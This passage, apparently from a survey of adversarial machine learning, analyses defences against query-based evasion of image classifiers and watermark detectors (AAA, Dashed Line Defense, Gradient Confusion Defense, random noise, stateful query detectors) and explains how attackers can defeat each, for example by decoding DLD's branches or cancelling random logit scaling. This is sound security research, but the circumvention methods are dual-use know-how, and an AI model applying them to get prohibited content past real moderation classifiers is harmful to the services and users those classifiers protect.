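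Chen and colleagues also argued that adaptive attacks are unlikely in practice, because the attacker doesn't know which defence she faces and would have to use queries to find out. That ignorance may protect a defence that hardly anyone uses, but it is a poor reason to rely on one that has been published with its code. The 100-query test also left an attacker few queries for trying anything complicated.

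AAA-sine has nearly the same weakness as the linear version. On any one stretch, the displayed score misleads either an attacker trying to lower it or one trying to raise it, but never both. Fu and colleagues exploited this with a "reverse" tactic, in which the attacker tries to lower the displayed score until 23 attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it until another 23 in a row fail, and keeps alternating. The attacker doesn't need to know where the stretches begin and end.

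Dashtbani and colleagues tested much the same idea, which they call the Pendulum attack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against AAA-sine, plain Square Attack succeeded on 45.8% of them. Changing direction after every ten failures raised the success rate to 81.4%. The average successful run also grew from 115 queries to 2,946, partly because the successes now included harder images. AAA-sine therefore makes score-based attacks need many more queries, but few attackers would use those attacks if a label-only attack can succeed in a few hundred.

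### A broken line

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth display will always have stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), published in February 2026, therefore jumps between two lines. It also uses intervals of length *τ*. If *b* is the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin *L*, the two branches are

upper: *b* + *hτ* + (1 − *h*)(*L* − *b*)

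lower: *b* + *hτ* − *h*(*L* − *b*)

where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With *τ* = 6 and *h* = 0.3, a true fall from 8 to 7 appears on the upper branch as a fall from 9.2 to 8.5, which is the right direction. On the lower branch it appears as a rise from 7.2 to 7.5. The true margin determines which branch applies. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues cut each interval into strips 0.12 wide and used the two branches in alternate strips.

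An attacker who only tries to lower the displayed margin soon gets stuck. With these settings, true margins of 8 and 7 are both in upper strips, while 6.9 is in a lower one. As she moves from 8 to 7 to 6.9, she sees 9.2, 8.5 and 7.53, so the attack seems to be working. But true margins of 6.8 and 6.7 are displayed as 8.36 and 7.59, so she rejects both improvements. She would accept a much worse picture, with a true margin of 8.6, because it is displayed as 7.02. She escapes only if a single edit takes the true margin below 6. Trying to raise the displayed margin instead doesn't help for long, because she soon reaches an upper strip, where a higher displayed margin does mean a higher true one.

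Fu and colleagues prove a bound on how often the ordinary attack can succeed. They assume that the picture starts with a margin of at least *τ*, that each edit changes the margin by less than *ε*, and that every picture lands on the upper branch with an independent probability *p*. The chance of success is then at most

*p*^⌊(*τ* − *ε*)/*ε*⌋

even with unlimited queries. For *τ* = 6, *ε* = 1 and *p* = ½, this is ½⁵, or about 3%. The bound depends heavily on the size of the steps, though. If an edit can change the margin by almost 2, it rises to 25%, and it doesn't cover pictures that start below 6. In the ImageNet test described below, the plain attack beat this randomised version of DLD on about 30% of pictures, which suggests that large steps or low starting margins were common.

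The proof covers a version that picks the branch at random, but Fu and colleagues recommend the deterministic one. If the branch were random, an attacker could send the same picture until she had seen both answers, then use the higher one, which always falls when the true margin falls. When the two branches are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (Fu and colleagues give five).

For their main test, Fu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, that the networks had classified correctly. They ran Square Attack with a budget of 2,500 queries and let each pixel value change by up to 0.05. Besides the standard rule and the reverse tactic, they tried an "explore" tactic, which accepts an apparently worse edit half the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts such edits often at first and less often later. The table shows the percentage of pictures that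 a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly.

| Attack tactic | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Explore | 36.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Reverse | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |

Worst-case accuracy was 22.2% with AAA-linear, 36.8% with AAA-sine and 60.9% with DLD, compared with 1.6% for the undefended network. The defences ranked in the same order on two other networks, with worst-case accuracies of 17.5%, 41.5% and 66.3% on a RegNet, and 40.6%, 56.3% and 81.4% on MaxViT, a vision transformer.

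Fu and colleagues call the DLD result a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, but this holds only if the attacker is limited to the four tactics they chose. Simulated annealing, the tactic that did best against DLD, is a poor attack. It left the undefended network at 58.1%, hardly lower than with DLD. At its starting temperature, it accepts about 96% of edits that appear to raise the margin by 1, so early on it makes very little use of the scores. DLD's worst result therefore shows how well the network resists something close to a random walk.

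An attacker who knows *τ* and *h* has a much better option that is not among the four tactics. Within an interval, displayed values above *b* + *hτ* come only from the upper branch, and those below it only from the lower. In the example, a displayed value between 7.8 and 12 must come from the upper branch and one between 6 and 7.8 from the lower. Once she knows the branch, she can solve for the true margin. A displayed value of 8.5 gives 6 + (8.5 − 7.8)/0.7 = 7, and one of 7.2 gives 6 + (7.8 − 7.2)/0.3 = 8. If the service returns enough digits, she can convert every answer and run the standard Square Attack, which reduced the undefended network to 1.6%.

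An attacker who knows *τ* and *h* can use Fu and colleagues' own formulas to tell which branch a picture is on, although they write that she cannot. If the service kept both values secret, she could probably estimate them by gradually changing a picture and watching for jumps in the displayed value. The underlying problem is that DLD gives each true margin its own displayed value, so it scrambles the information without removing any. Rounding is crude, but it does remove some information.

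DLD also does nothing against label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't move the decision boundary. The best score-based tactic against DLD fooled the WideResNet on 39% of pictures with 2,500 queries, a much smaller share than DPAttack achieved on a ResNet-50 with 1,000. The networks differ, but an attacker who couldn't decode DLD would do well to switch to a label-only attack.

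### Misdirecting the gradient

AAA and DLD change the margin by a fixed rule, whatever the picture. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, calculates a separate change for each picture. Write *f* for the true margin between the top two probabilities and *f̃* for the margin that the attacker sees. GCD looks for altered probabilities *ỹ* that

minimise ⟨∇*f*(*x*), ∇*f̃*(*x*)⟩ subject to ‖*y* − *ỹ*‖₁ ≤ *ξ*

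The defence minimises the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. The total size of the changes to the probabilities can be at most *ξ*, which Javeri and colleagues set to 0.5. If a picture scores 0.91 for "knife" and 0.06 for "spoon", changing these to 0.66 and 0.31 reaches the limit. The altered scores must also add up to one and keep the same class on top.

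GCD needs the model's Jacobian *J*, the table of how much each logit changes with each pixel, to work out which way the displayed gradient will point. A company that rents a classifier through an interface could add DLD to the scores it receives, but it couldn't add GCD without access to the model.

Javeri and colleagues solve the problem only approximately, because the altered scores help determine the very gradient that the defence needs in order to choose them. They get round this by assuming that the altered logits respond to each pixel as the true ones do. This gives a target for the slope of the displayed margin with respect to the logits:

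*g\** = −*J*ᵀ*J* ∇_z *f*

where ∇_z *f* is the same slope for the true margin. A numerical solver then looks for permitted scores that come close to the target. If the top class changes in the process, GCD restores it by hand. On ImageNet the solver adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores, to save time. The defence adds about 15% to the time the model takes to answer.

They also show how a misdirected gradient would mislead a random search. If the angle between the true and displayed gradients is *θ*, a random edit is misjudged with a probability of at least *θ*/π, minus a correction that grows with the size of the edit and the number of dimensions. For very small edits, about half would be misjudged at 90 degrees and about 28% at 50 degrees.

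On ten ImageNet pictures, the average angles ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the mean was 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. An angle below 90 degrees means the displayed gradient still points partly downhill. At 28 degrees, a very small edit would get the wrong verdict only about 16% of the time, which seems too low to account for GCD's results by itself. Javeri and colleagues say the angles help explain the results but do not establish the cause.

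The results against ordinary attacks are good. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, GCD reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while AAA-sine reduced it to 43.4%. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, GCD reduced it from 97.9% to 33.8%, and AAA-sine reduced it to 26.7%.

The adaptive tests are less informative. Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. Averaging ten answers to the same query succeeded on 24.0% of images, and the Pendulum attack succeeded on 30.1%. They compare the higher figure with AAA's worst result, 40.5%, and conclude that GCD is more robust. But plain Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8% of images against GCD, so both adaptive attacks did worse than one not adapted to the defence.

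It isn't surprising that they did no better. GCD always gives the same answer to the same picture, so averaging ten answers wastes nine queries. Dashtbani and colleagues designed the Pendulum attack for AAA's regular reversals, which GCD doesn't have. An attack designed for GCD might start with the 980 ImageNet scores that the solver changes only by multiplying them all by a common factor. Until someone tries an attack like that, 33.8% is only a lower limit on what a well-informed score-based attacker could achieve. Like the other two, GCD keeps the label, so label-only attacks work as before.

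### What honest users lose

If the only reason to alter scores rather than hide them is to serve honest users, it matters how useful the altered scores are. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model labels pictures with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels are right. Chen and colleagues report that AAA-linear reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% with no defence to 2.5%, and Dashtbani and colleagues found that AAA-sine reduced it from 2.7% to 2.2% on another network.

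A defence with a low average error can still make large errors on single pictures. Javeri and colleagues measured how much each defence changed the probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, summing the changes over all classes, so the largest possible total for a picture is 2. AAA changed them by 0.28 on average and 1.60 at worst, and GCD by 0.58 on average and 1.25 at worst. GCD's average exceeds its own limit of 0.5, presumably because it rescales the scores and repairs the label after the solver has finished.

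DLD guarantees only that the displayed margin will be within *τ* of the true one, which is a weak guarantee when *τ* is 6. In a two-class classifier with the settings from Fu and colleagues' main experiments, a true margin of 5.9 (99.7% confidence) appears as 0.03 (51%), and a true margin of 0.05 (51%) appears as 1.84 (86%). If a hospital sent every scan with a displayed confidence below 80% to a doctor, it would send the scan with a true confidence of 99.7% but not the one with a true confidence of 51%.

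Fu and colleagues suggest a larger *τ* where exact scores matter less, which strengthens the defence but distorts the scores further. Dashtbani and colleagues say the scores matter a great deal in medicine, where a decision may depend on high confidence, and in detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data, which tend to have a small gap between the top two classes. Both uses depend on the score for a single case, which can be misleading even when scores are well calibrated on average. The marketplace only has to accept or reject a photograph, so it can return the label alone without affecting its honest sellers. This protects it against evasion at least as well as any of the three defences.

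## Adding randomness to the answers

Unlike AAA, DLD and GCD, some defences let chance affect the answer, so an attacker who compares two pictures can't tell whether the answers differ because of her edit or because of the noise. Watermark designers tried this first, and by 2009 they had a general argument that it doesn't stop an attacker who makes enough queries. The argument also applies to classifiers, but the number of queries she needs depends on the attack.

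### Random watermark detectors

*Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a Philips patent by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues (2002), describes a detector with two thresholds. It always returns yes when the correlation is above the upper threshold, always returns no when it is below the lower one, and chooses at random in between. The simplest version chooses yes or no with equal probability, but this reveals the upper threshold, because an attacker who slowly fades a marked image will get her first no soon after crossing it. The inventors therefore made the probability of a yes rise smoothly from the lower threshold to the upper one.

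Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, calculated that a detector reveals at most one bit about the watermark per query, and proposed a way to reduce this by orders of magnitude. A random zone can easily do so. Suppose an attacker has an image that gets a yes half the time. She changes one pixel, which raises the probability to 51% if the secret pattern is positive there and lowers it to 49% if the pattern is negative. One answer then gives her

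1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.0003 bits

so she needs roughly 3,500 answers to learn one sign. With a sharp threshold, she would need only one.

A second design combines many detectors. *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005) calculates the correlation separately for many random subsets of the image's frequency coefficients and returns the median. The design is meant to stop an attacker who sets a few coefficients to huge values and tries every combination of signs until the detector responds. That attack works on two or three coefficients at a time against an ordinary correlation detector that reports the strength of the mark, because a few huge values with the right signs outweigh all the other coefficients.

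A median ignores a few extreme values. In Venkatesan and Jakubowski's tests, each of 500 subsets contained 1.25% of the watermarked coefficients. Ten altered coefficients affect only about 12% of the subsets, so the median stayed close to zero even when all ten signs were right. An attacker has to alter 56 coefficients to affect more than half of the subsets, and 56 coefficients have 2⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs. In the tests, the attack succeeded completely only with 64 to 128 coefficients.

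The detector could also draw new subsets for every query. Venkatesan and Jakubowski argued that an attacker would then gain little from combining the answers to related queries.

### The p-boundary

An attacker can combine answers because each one uses a new random draw. El Choubassi and Moulin presented a successful attack on randomized detectors in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007). Their later paper, *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), gave a general method that reduces a randomized detector to an equivalent deterministic one.

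For any image *x*, a random detector returns yes with a fixed probability π(*x*). The attacker picks a value *p*, such as one half, and imagines a second, deterministic detector that returns yes whenever π(*x*) is greater than *p*. Its boundary, the surface where π(*x*) = *p*, is the p-boundary that Quiring and colleagues describe. She can imitate the second detector by sending an image several times and counting the yeses, so she can find a point on its boundary by binary search and run a sensitivity attack or a Newton attack from there. At the end, she moves the image a little further, until the real detector almost never returns yes.

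The p-boundary is often easier to attack than a designer might expect. In the Philips detector, the probability of a yes depends only on the correlation, so every p-boundary is a flat surface parallel to the original one, and the attacker can recover the secret pattern the same way as before. With random subsets, the median gives little protection against small edits. If an edit slightly raises the correlation in 1.25% of the subsets, the median and the mean both rise on average by 1.25% of that amount. The median protects against a few huge changes, but an attacker near the boundary can make small changes and average the results.

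El Choubassi and Moulin concluded that a random detector "inherits the weaknesses of the equivalent deterministic detector". A random zone also has an outer edge, where the detector no longer always returns yes, and an attacker can treat that edge as an ordinary boundary. *On the combination of randomized thresholds and non-parametric boundaries* (2014) proposed making the outer edge irregular to prevent this. Against two attacks that use only yes-or-no answers, the combination did about as well as the random zone alone, so its main benefit was protecting the edge.

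A similar result holds for classifiers. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a random mixture of classifiers resists attack better than any of the fixed classifiers it draws on. But with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the random one. This is because the random classifier's error rate under the worst possible attack equals the average error rate of its deterministic *p*-boundary classifiers over all values of *p*, so at least one of them is no worse than the average. The result concerns which inputs an attacker can get misclassified, not how many queries that takes. Randomness might still be worthwhile if it greatly increases the number of queries needed.

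### What averaging costs

Suppose a service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a score, and an edit lowers the true score by 0.01. If the attacker sends each picture once, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and she judges the edit correctly only 53% of the time. If she sends each picture *n* times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.1 × √(2/*n*). For the true difference to equal two standard deviations, she needs

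0.1 × √(2/*n*) = 0.005, so *n* = 800.

She uses 1,600 queries instead of two, and is then right about 98% of the time.

In general, the attacker needs 8(*σ*/*Δ*)² repeats per picture, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *Δ* is the true difference in score. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of queries. But the attacker can choose a larger edit, which may change the score more. If the edit lowers the score by 0.1, eight repeats per picture are enough.

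An attacker who estimates a gradient may not need to repeat queries, because she already averages over many random patterns. The noise in 800 answers about different patterns cancels out as well as the noise in 800 answers about the same one, and she learns about more directions by using different patterns.

Much the same rule applies to yes-or-no detectors. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin model an attacker who uses binary searches to measure the detector's internal score. She starts each search at a random point so that her measurement errors differ and average out. If she takes *ρ* measurements per pixel, each with noise variance *σ*², the variance of her estimate of the watermark is at best proportional to *σ*²/*ρ*. The designer can change the constant of proportionality, but this makes the detector's error exponent worse.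 The error exponent is how quickly the detector's mistakes become rarer as images get larger. In one image example, accepting a 6% fall in the exponent reduced the information in each measurement from 3,183 to 411. The attacker would still succeed, but would need nearly eight times as many measurements.

The Philips inventors anticipated repeated queries. Another version of their detector seeds the random-number generator from the image itself, for instance with the sum of all its pixel values. The same image then always gets the same answer, so sending it 800 times reveals no more than sending it once. But if the attacker changes one pixel by one grey level, the sum changes and the detector makes a new random draw. She can therefore send 800 copies with different invisible changes, whose true scores are almost identical, and average the answers.

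An attacker can average away noise that varies between near copies of a picture. The designer could prevent this by using a coarser seed, so that near copies share the same noise. But the pictures an attacker wants to compare are also near copies, so the shared noise cancels when she subtracts one score from the other. The noise would interfere only with the minority of comparisons in which the two pictures have different seeds.

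### Noise in the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, pointed out that query-based attacks on classifiers rely on each answer corresponding exactly to the picture sent. They added a little random noise to each picture before classifying it, and reported that this neutralised most of the eight attacks they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the same idea and called it Random Noise Defense (RND). The service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *ν* to every pixel value, so an attacker who tests a pattern *u* at size *μ* sees

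[*f*(*x* + *μu* + *νv*₁) − *f*(*x* + *νv*₂)] / *μ*

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are new random patterns chosen by the service. Their theory depends on the ratio *ν*/*μ*. For attacks that estimate gradients, their bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to (*ν*/*μ* + 0.71)². The bound is about six times as high as without noise when the two sizes are equal, and about 860 times as high when the noise is 20 times larger than the attacker's test patterns.

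This bound is less reassuring for a defender than it looks, because it gives the maximum number of queries an attacker will need, and a defender needs to know the minimum. Fu and colleagues make the same criticism. For random search, Qin and colleagues similarly give only a maximum probability that the noise reverses a verdict. If the attacker tests Gaussian patterns, their approximations put this maximum at roughly 2*ν*/*μ*, which exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the noise is more than half the size of the patterns.

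Qin and colleagues also argue that averaging has a limited effect, because their bound doesn't fall to zero however many times the attacker repeats each query. But with unlimited repeats, she would learn the average score over all noisy versions of a picture, which is the score-based counterpart of the p-boundary. That average has no randomness left in it, so she can attack it like any other function.

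In one test, Qin and colleagues set the noise to 0.02, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.05, and gave each attack 10,000 queries per ImageNet picture, counting repeated queries. The table shows how often four score-based attacks succeeded when they averaged one, five or ten answers per point. NES and Bandit estimate gradients, while Square Attack and SignHunter search for changes that lower the margin.

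| Attack | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| SignHunter | 46.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| NES | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |

Averaging helped three of the four attacks. It made NES slightly worse, because querying each point ten times leaves only a tenth as many rounds. NES was also using test patterns 20 times smaller than the noise. An informed attacker would use larger ones, and Qin and colleagues found that NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 pictures when patterns and noise were both 0.01. They say earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise by ignoring this option. However, very large patterns give a poor estimate of the local slope, which limits how far an attacker can increase their size.

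When Qin and colleagues tuned both the size of the changes and the number of repeats, Square Attack succeeded on 89.9% of ImageNet pictures against a ResNet-50 with RND. Successful runs took 82 queries on average, up from 77 without RND. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 88.4% of pictures, but RND raised the average from 137 queries to 762. RND did much better against some weaker attacks, and it can strengthen other defences. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples resisted Square Attack on 15.9% of pictures by itself and 38.6% with RND, partly because such a network tolerates more noise.

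RND did better in Fu and colleagues' tests. On pictures that an undefended WideResNet-50 always classified correctly, accuracy without an attack fell to 97.4% with noise of 0.01 and 95.8% with noise of 0.02. Under the standard Square Attack, RND raised accuracy from 1.6% to 46.4% with the smaller noise and 53.3% with the larger. The smaller query budget, 2,500 rather than 10,000, can't explain much of the difference, because if the successful runs in Qin and colleagues' tuned test averaged 82 queries, at most about 3% of them can have used more than 2,500. The networks also differed, but a likelier explanation is that none of Fu and colleagues' four tactics averages repeated answers or adjusts the size of its changes to suit the noise. Their figures therefore probably overstate how well RND holds up against an attacker who knows about it.

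The noise is certain to harm honest users. At the two noise levels, about one in 38 and one in 24 pictures that the network would have labelled correctly get the wrong label. The noise may even help a knife seller, because she needs the wrong label only once. If her picture is close enough to the boundary for noise to change "knife" to "spoon" one time in ten, she can keep uploading it until that happens.

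### Noise inside the network and in the scores

Hung-Quang and colleagues (2024) add noise to a network's hidden features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The score changes by approximately the noise multiplied by the score's slope with respect to those features. The defender can therefore choose layers where a little noise greatly disturbs the attacker's comparisons. As with RND, the noise can change a label. The defence also draws new noise for each query, and Javeri and colleagues include it among those that attackers can overcome by averaging or by using more queries.

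Random logit scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues proposed in 2026, multiplies all the logits by the same random number. If that number is positive, the order of the classes stays the same, so the defence never changes the predicted label. The margin between the top two logits does vary from query to query. Suppose the multiplier is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. An attacker who has lowered the true margin from 8 to 7 then sees a smaller margin only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

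But if the service returns probabilities for three or more classes, an attacker may be able to remove the randomness without averaging. Let *s* be the multiplier and *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ the original logits. The logarithms of the returned probabilities satisfy

(ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₃) = *s*(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *s*(*z*₁ − *z*₃) = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits in an answer by the same random number. An attacker can cancel that number by dividing the gap between the top two classes' logits by a gap that involves the third class. This ratio falls to zero as the second class catches up with the first, so she can minimise it instead of the margin, and a single query gives her its value without noise. She can make the ratio steadier by replacing the third class with the average of all the others. The method needs scores with enough decimal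 places, and it fails if the service returns only the top two classes.

### When only the label is random

Random logit scaling has no effect on a label-only attack, but noise in the input or the hidden features can affect one because it sometimes changes the label. Much of the evidence on how well label-only attacks work against randomness comes from watermarking, where the attacker usually gets only yes-or-no answers. Tondi and colleagues write that attackers in that setting can average out the randomness.

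For a classifier, a simple model gives a rough idea of how much the noise hinders an attacker. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it can change the label, and with RND that part has a standard deviation of *ν*. With *ν* = 0.02, labels are unreliable only within a Euclidean distance of about 0.04 from the boundary. Qin and colleagues' ImageNet tests allow changes of up to 5 on the same scale. A binary search over a distance of 5 would get about six reliable answers before reaching the unreliable zone, and by then it would have located the boundary to within 0.08. Real boundaries curve, so the noise may also shift the surface the attacker finds, but she can still search for the shifted surface.

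HopSkipJump has to work inside the unreliable zone, because it estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of slightly perturbed copies. If the perturbations have size *μ*, noise of size *ν* reduces the accuracy of the estimate (the cosine) by a factor of *μ*/√(*μ*² + *ν*²). To make up for it, the attacker needs

1 + (*ν*/*μ*)²

times as many copies. This is twice as many if the two sizes are equal and ten times as many if the noise is three times larger. She can again use larger perturbations, up to the point where the curve of the boundary spoils the estimate.

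Attacks that keep a change only when the label stays wrong can need fewer repeat queries, because the attacker can recheck only the apparent successes. If noise produces a false success 5% of the time, two rechecks reduce this to about one in 8,000. Most failed attempts need no repeats, although the attacker will sometimes discard a good change because of one noisy answer.

### When more queries are enough

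Randomness multiplies the number of queries an attack needs, so its value depends on how many the attack needed without it. Venkatesan and Jakubowski suggested that a detector could also wait a tenth of a second before each answer. With that delay, a sensitivity attack with 655,360 queries takes 18 hours. If noise multiplied the queries by 800, as in the averaging example, the attack would take about 20 months. DPAttack needs about 20 queries per success on commercial services, so with the same delay and increase it would take only 27 minutes.

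A much smaller increase in the number of queries an attack needs can matter if the service already limits them. Under the second BOWS contest's opening limit of 30 queries a day, an attack that needs 39 queries takes two days, and one that needs ten times as many takes 13. An attacker who can open more accounts can shorten the wait. A service that stores queries may gain more from the noise, because every repeat or near copy sent to average it out is another query that could reveal the attack.

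## Detecting queries near the boundary or along a line

In 2014, Barni, Tondi and two colleagues proposed two metadetectors, the watermarking version of a stateful defence. Each decides whether a batch of queries includes an attack, without changing the watermark detector. One counts queries close to the detector's boundary, and the other tests for queries that lie on one line. If either finds an attack, the owner can ban the sender or switch to a more complicated boundary.

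### Counting queries near the boundary

To count queries near the boundary, the owner defines a zone on either side of it, narrow enough that images from honest users rarely fall inside. Suppose 1% of honest users' queries fall in the zone, each independently. About one in 7,000 batches of 50 such queries will have five or more in the zone. An attacker can put five queries in the zone with a single ten-step binary search.

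The count works against any search method that has to probe the boundary. But the calculation depends on honest users' queries being independent, and they may not be. An honest seller of sporks might upload fifty pictures that all lie close to the boundary between "fork" and "spoon".

An attacker can also hide attack queries among harmless ones. According to Tondi and colleagues, a 2015 analysis of such mixed batches guaranteed detection only if the number of attack queries grows faster than the logarithm of the number of pixels. This condition is a growth rate, so a service can't use it to work out how many queries it will need to see. The natural logarithm of 150,528 is only about 12, for example, but that doesn't mean 12 attack queries are enough for detection.

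### Testing for a line

The line test needs far fewer attack queries. It compares two hypotheses about a batch of *N* queries. Under the null hypothesis, every query is an honest image, marked or unmarked, and the images have nothing to do with one another. Under the alternative, *D* of the queries are dummies that look just like honest ones, and the other *N* − *D* (at least three) come from a line search. Each query on the line is a blend of a marked image *y*_M and an unmarked image *y*_U:

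*yᵢ* = *ψᵢy*_M + (1 − *ψᵢ*)*y*_U + *nᵢ*

Here *ψᵢ* is a number between 0 and 1, and *nᵢ* is a small error from rounding the pixel values.

The tests use the covariance matrix of the queries, a table with one row and one column per query. Each entry measures how much two of the images vary together from pixel to pixel. For unrelated images, the entries off the diagonal are close to zero. If a batch contains images of a knife, a spoon and the halfway blend of the two, subtracting half of each original from the blend leaves only rounding error, which almost never happens with unrelated photographs.

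The determinant of the matrix shows whether any such cancellation exists. Let *σ*_X² be the variance of the pixel values in an ordinary image and *σ*_N² the variance of the rounding error. For *N* unrelated queries, the determinant of the true covariance matrix is *σ*_X² raised to the power *N*. Each query on the line after the first two replaces one factor of *σ*_X² with *σ*_N². If *σ*_X² is 10 and *σ*_N² is 1, the determinant is 1,000 for three unrelated images and 100 for the knife, the spoon and their blend. Another test uses the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is the lowest variance that any weighted sum of the queries can have when the squared weights add up to one. In the same example, it falls from 10 to about 0.65.

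These tests are shortcuts, since a standard likelihood test would have to try every subset of the batch that might lie on a line. Tondi and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 892 years for a batch of 50, at a million optimisations per second.

Three queries are enough to detect an attack if every query in the batch belongs to it. In simulations with 20,000-pixel images, the original line test missed such an attack with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰, at a false-positive rate of about 10⁻²⁰ per batch. Detection is harder when the attacker mixes in dummy queries. Tondi and colleagues also simulated signals with only 400 components and concluded that their tests can find 3 aligned queries among 297 dummies.

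That seems optimistic, at least for the determinant. With the variances they used, the three aligned queries reduce it by a factor of 10. But their formula implies that it typically varies by a factor of about 5 between batches by chance, so even the best threshold would misjudge about a quarter of batches. For a batch of 300 larger images, with 150,528 values each, the same formula gives a chance variation of only about 6%, so a tenfold reduction would be unmistakable.

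However, the formula assumes that pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Tondi and colleagues tried the tests on real photographs cut into small blocks, with four queries on a line and four dummies in each attack batch. They measured how well the smallest eigenvalue separated attacks from honest batches on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 0.69 (no overlap). The separation was 0.15 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.26 for 64 by 64. They chose small blocks partly to make the overlap visible, and whole photographs would probably do better, since separation improved with block size. Even at 0.26, though, attack and honest batches overlapped a lot, despite half the queries in each attack batch being malicious.

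The null hypothesis also rules out nearly identical queries, which honest users often send. If a seller uploads two nearly identical photographs of the same knife, the difference between them is almost zero, and the determinant falls towards zero just as it does for a line search. The covariance tests therefore detect near copies as well as lines, which makes them more useful against attacks on neural networks. HopSkipJump's cloud of slightly altered pictures would trigger them. So would four points on one of SurFree's arcs, since they all lie in a plane and any one of them is a weighted sum of the other three. But a service that receives bursts of similar photographs from honest users would get false alarms.

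Batch size is another difficulty. If the batch is too large, the attack may be over before the test runs, and if it is too small, the attacker can spread her queries over many batches. A test that examines each batch separately can't detect an attacker who sends one attack query in each batch of 300. Having to send 300 times as many queries looked like a serious drawback in 2017, when attacks already needed many thousands. But an attack that takes 39 queries, the median for DPAttack, would need 11,700 in total, which would cost about $12 at a dollar per thousand.

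### From watermarks to decision trees

In 2018, Quiring and colleagues tested the boundary count on a machine-learning model as a defence against model extraction. The model was a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of questions such as "Is the alcohol content above 11%?" Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the predicted class. Each leaf covers a box in the space of possible inputs, and the thresholds in the questions set the sides of the box.

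The attack came from Tramèr, Zhang and three colleagues, who had used it in 2016 to copy decision trees hosted by BigML, an online machine-learning service. BigML returned a confidence score with each label, and the score could identify the leaf that an input reached. The attacker starts with any input and notes its leaf. She then varies one feature, keeping the rest fixed, and uses binary search over that feature's whole range to find each value where the leaf changes. This shows where the first leaf's box begins and ends along that feature, and it reveals new leaves. She repeats this for every feature and every new leaf until she has the whole tree.

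Nearly all of these queries fall close to a threshold. Quiring and colleagues therefore place a margin along the inside of each leaf's box, with a width that depends on how the training data are spread within the box. For each leaf, the defence tracks the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it, and it averages these ratios over all leaves. It reports an attack when the average exceeds 0.3.

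The defence was tested on five small public datasets. Half of each was used to train the tree and set the margins, and the other half served as an honest user's queries. The table shows the share of leaves the attacker recovered.

| Dataset | Average number of leaves | Queries to copy the whole tree without a defence | Leaves recovered before blocking | With 40 random cover queries per attack query | With 40 cover queries drawn from half the training data |
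|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 20% | 46% | 100% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% | 100% |

The defence worked well against the original attack. On Wine Quality it blocked the attacker after 978 queries, when she had 11% of the leaves. The honest users' ratios never rose above 0.2, so the defence raised no false alarms. But the test included only 25 honest sequences, five for each of five datasets. A defence that wrongly flagged one honest sequence in twenty would have had a 28% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

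Quiring and colleagues also tried answering at random after detecting an attack, instead of blocking the attacker. The attacker recovered exactly the same share of leaves as when she was blocked, because the defence caught her at the same point. But she didn't know she had been caught, and the random answers made her binary searches find boundaries that didn't exist, which led to more searches. Quiring and colleagues stopped each run after a million queries.

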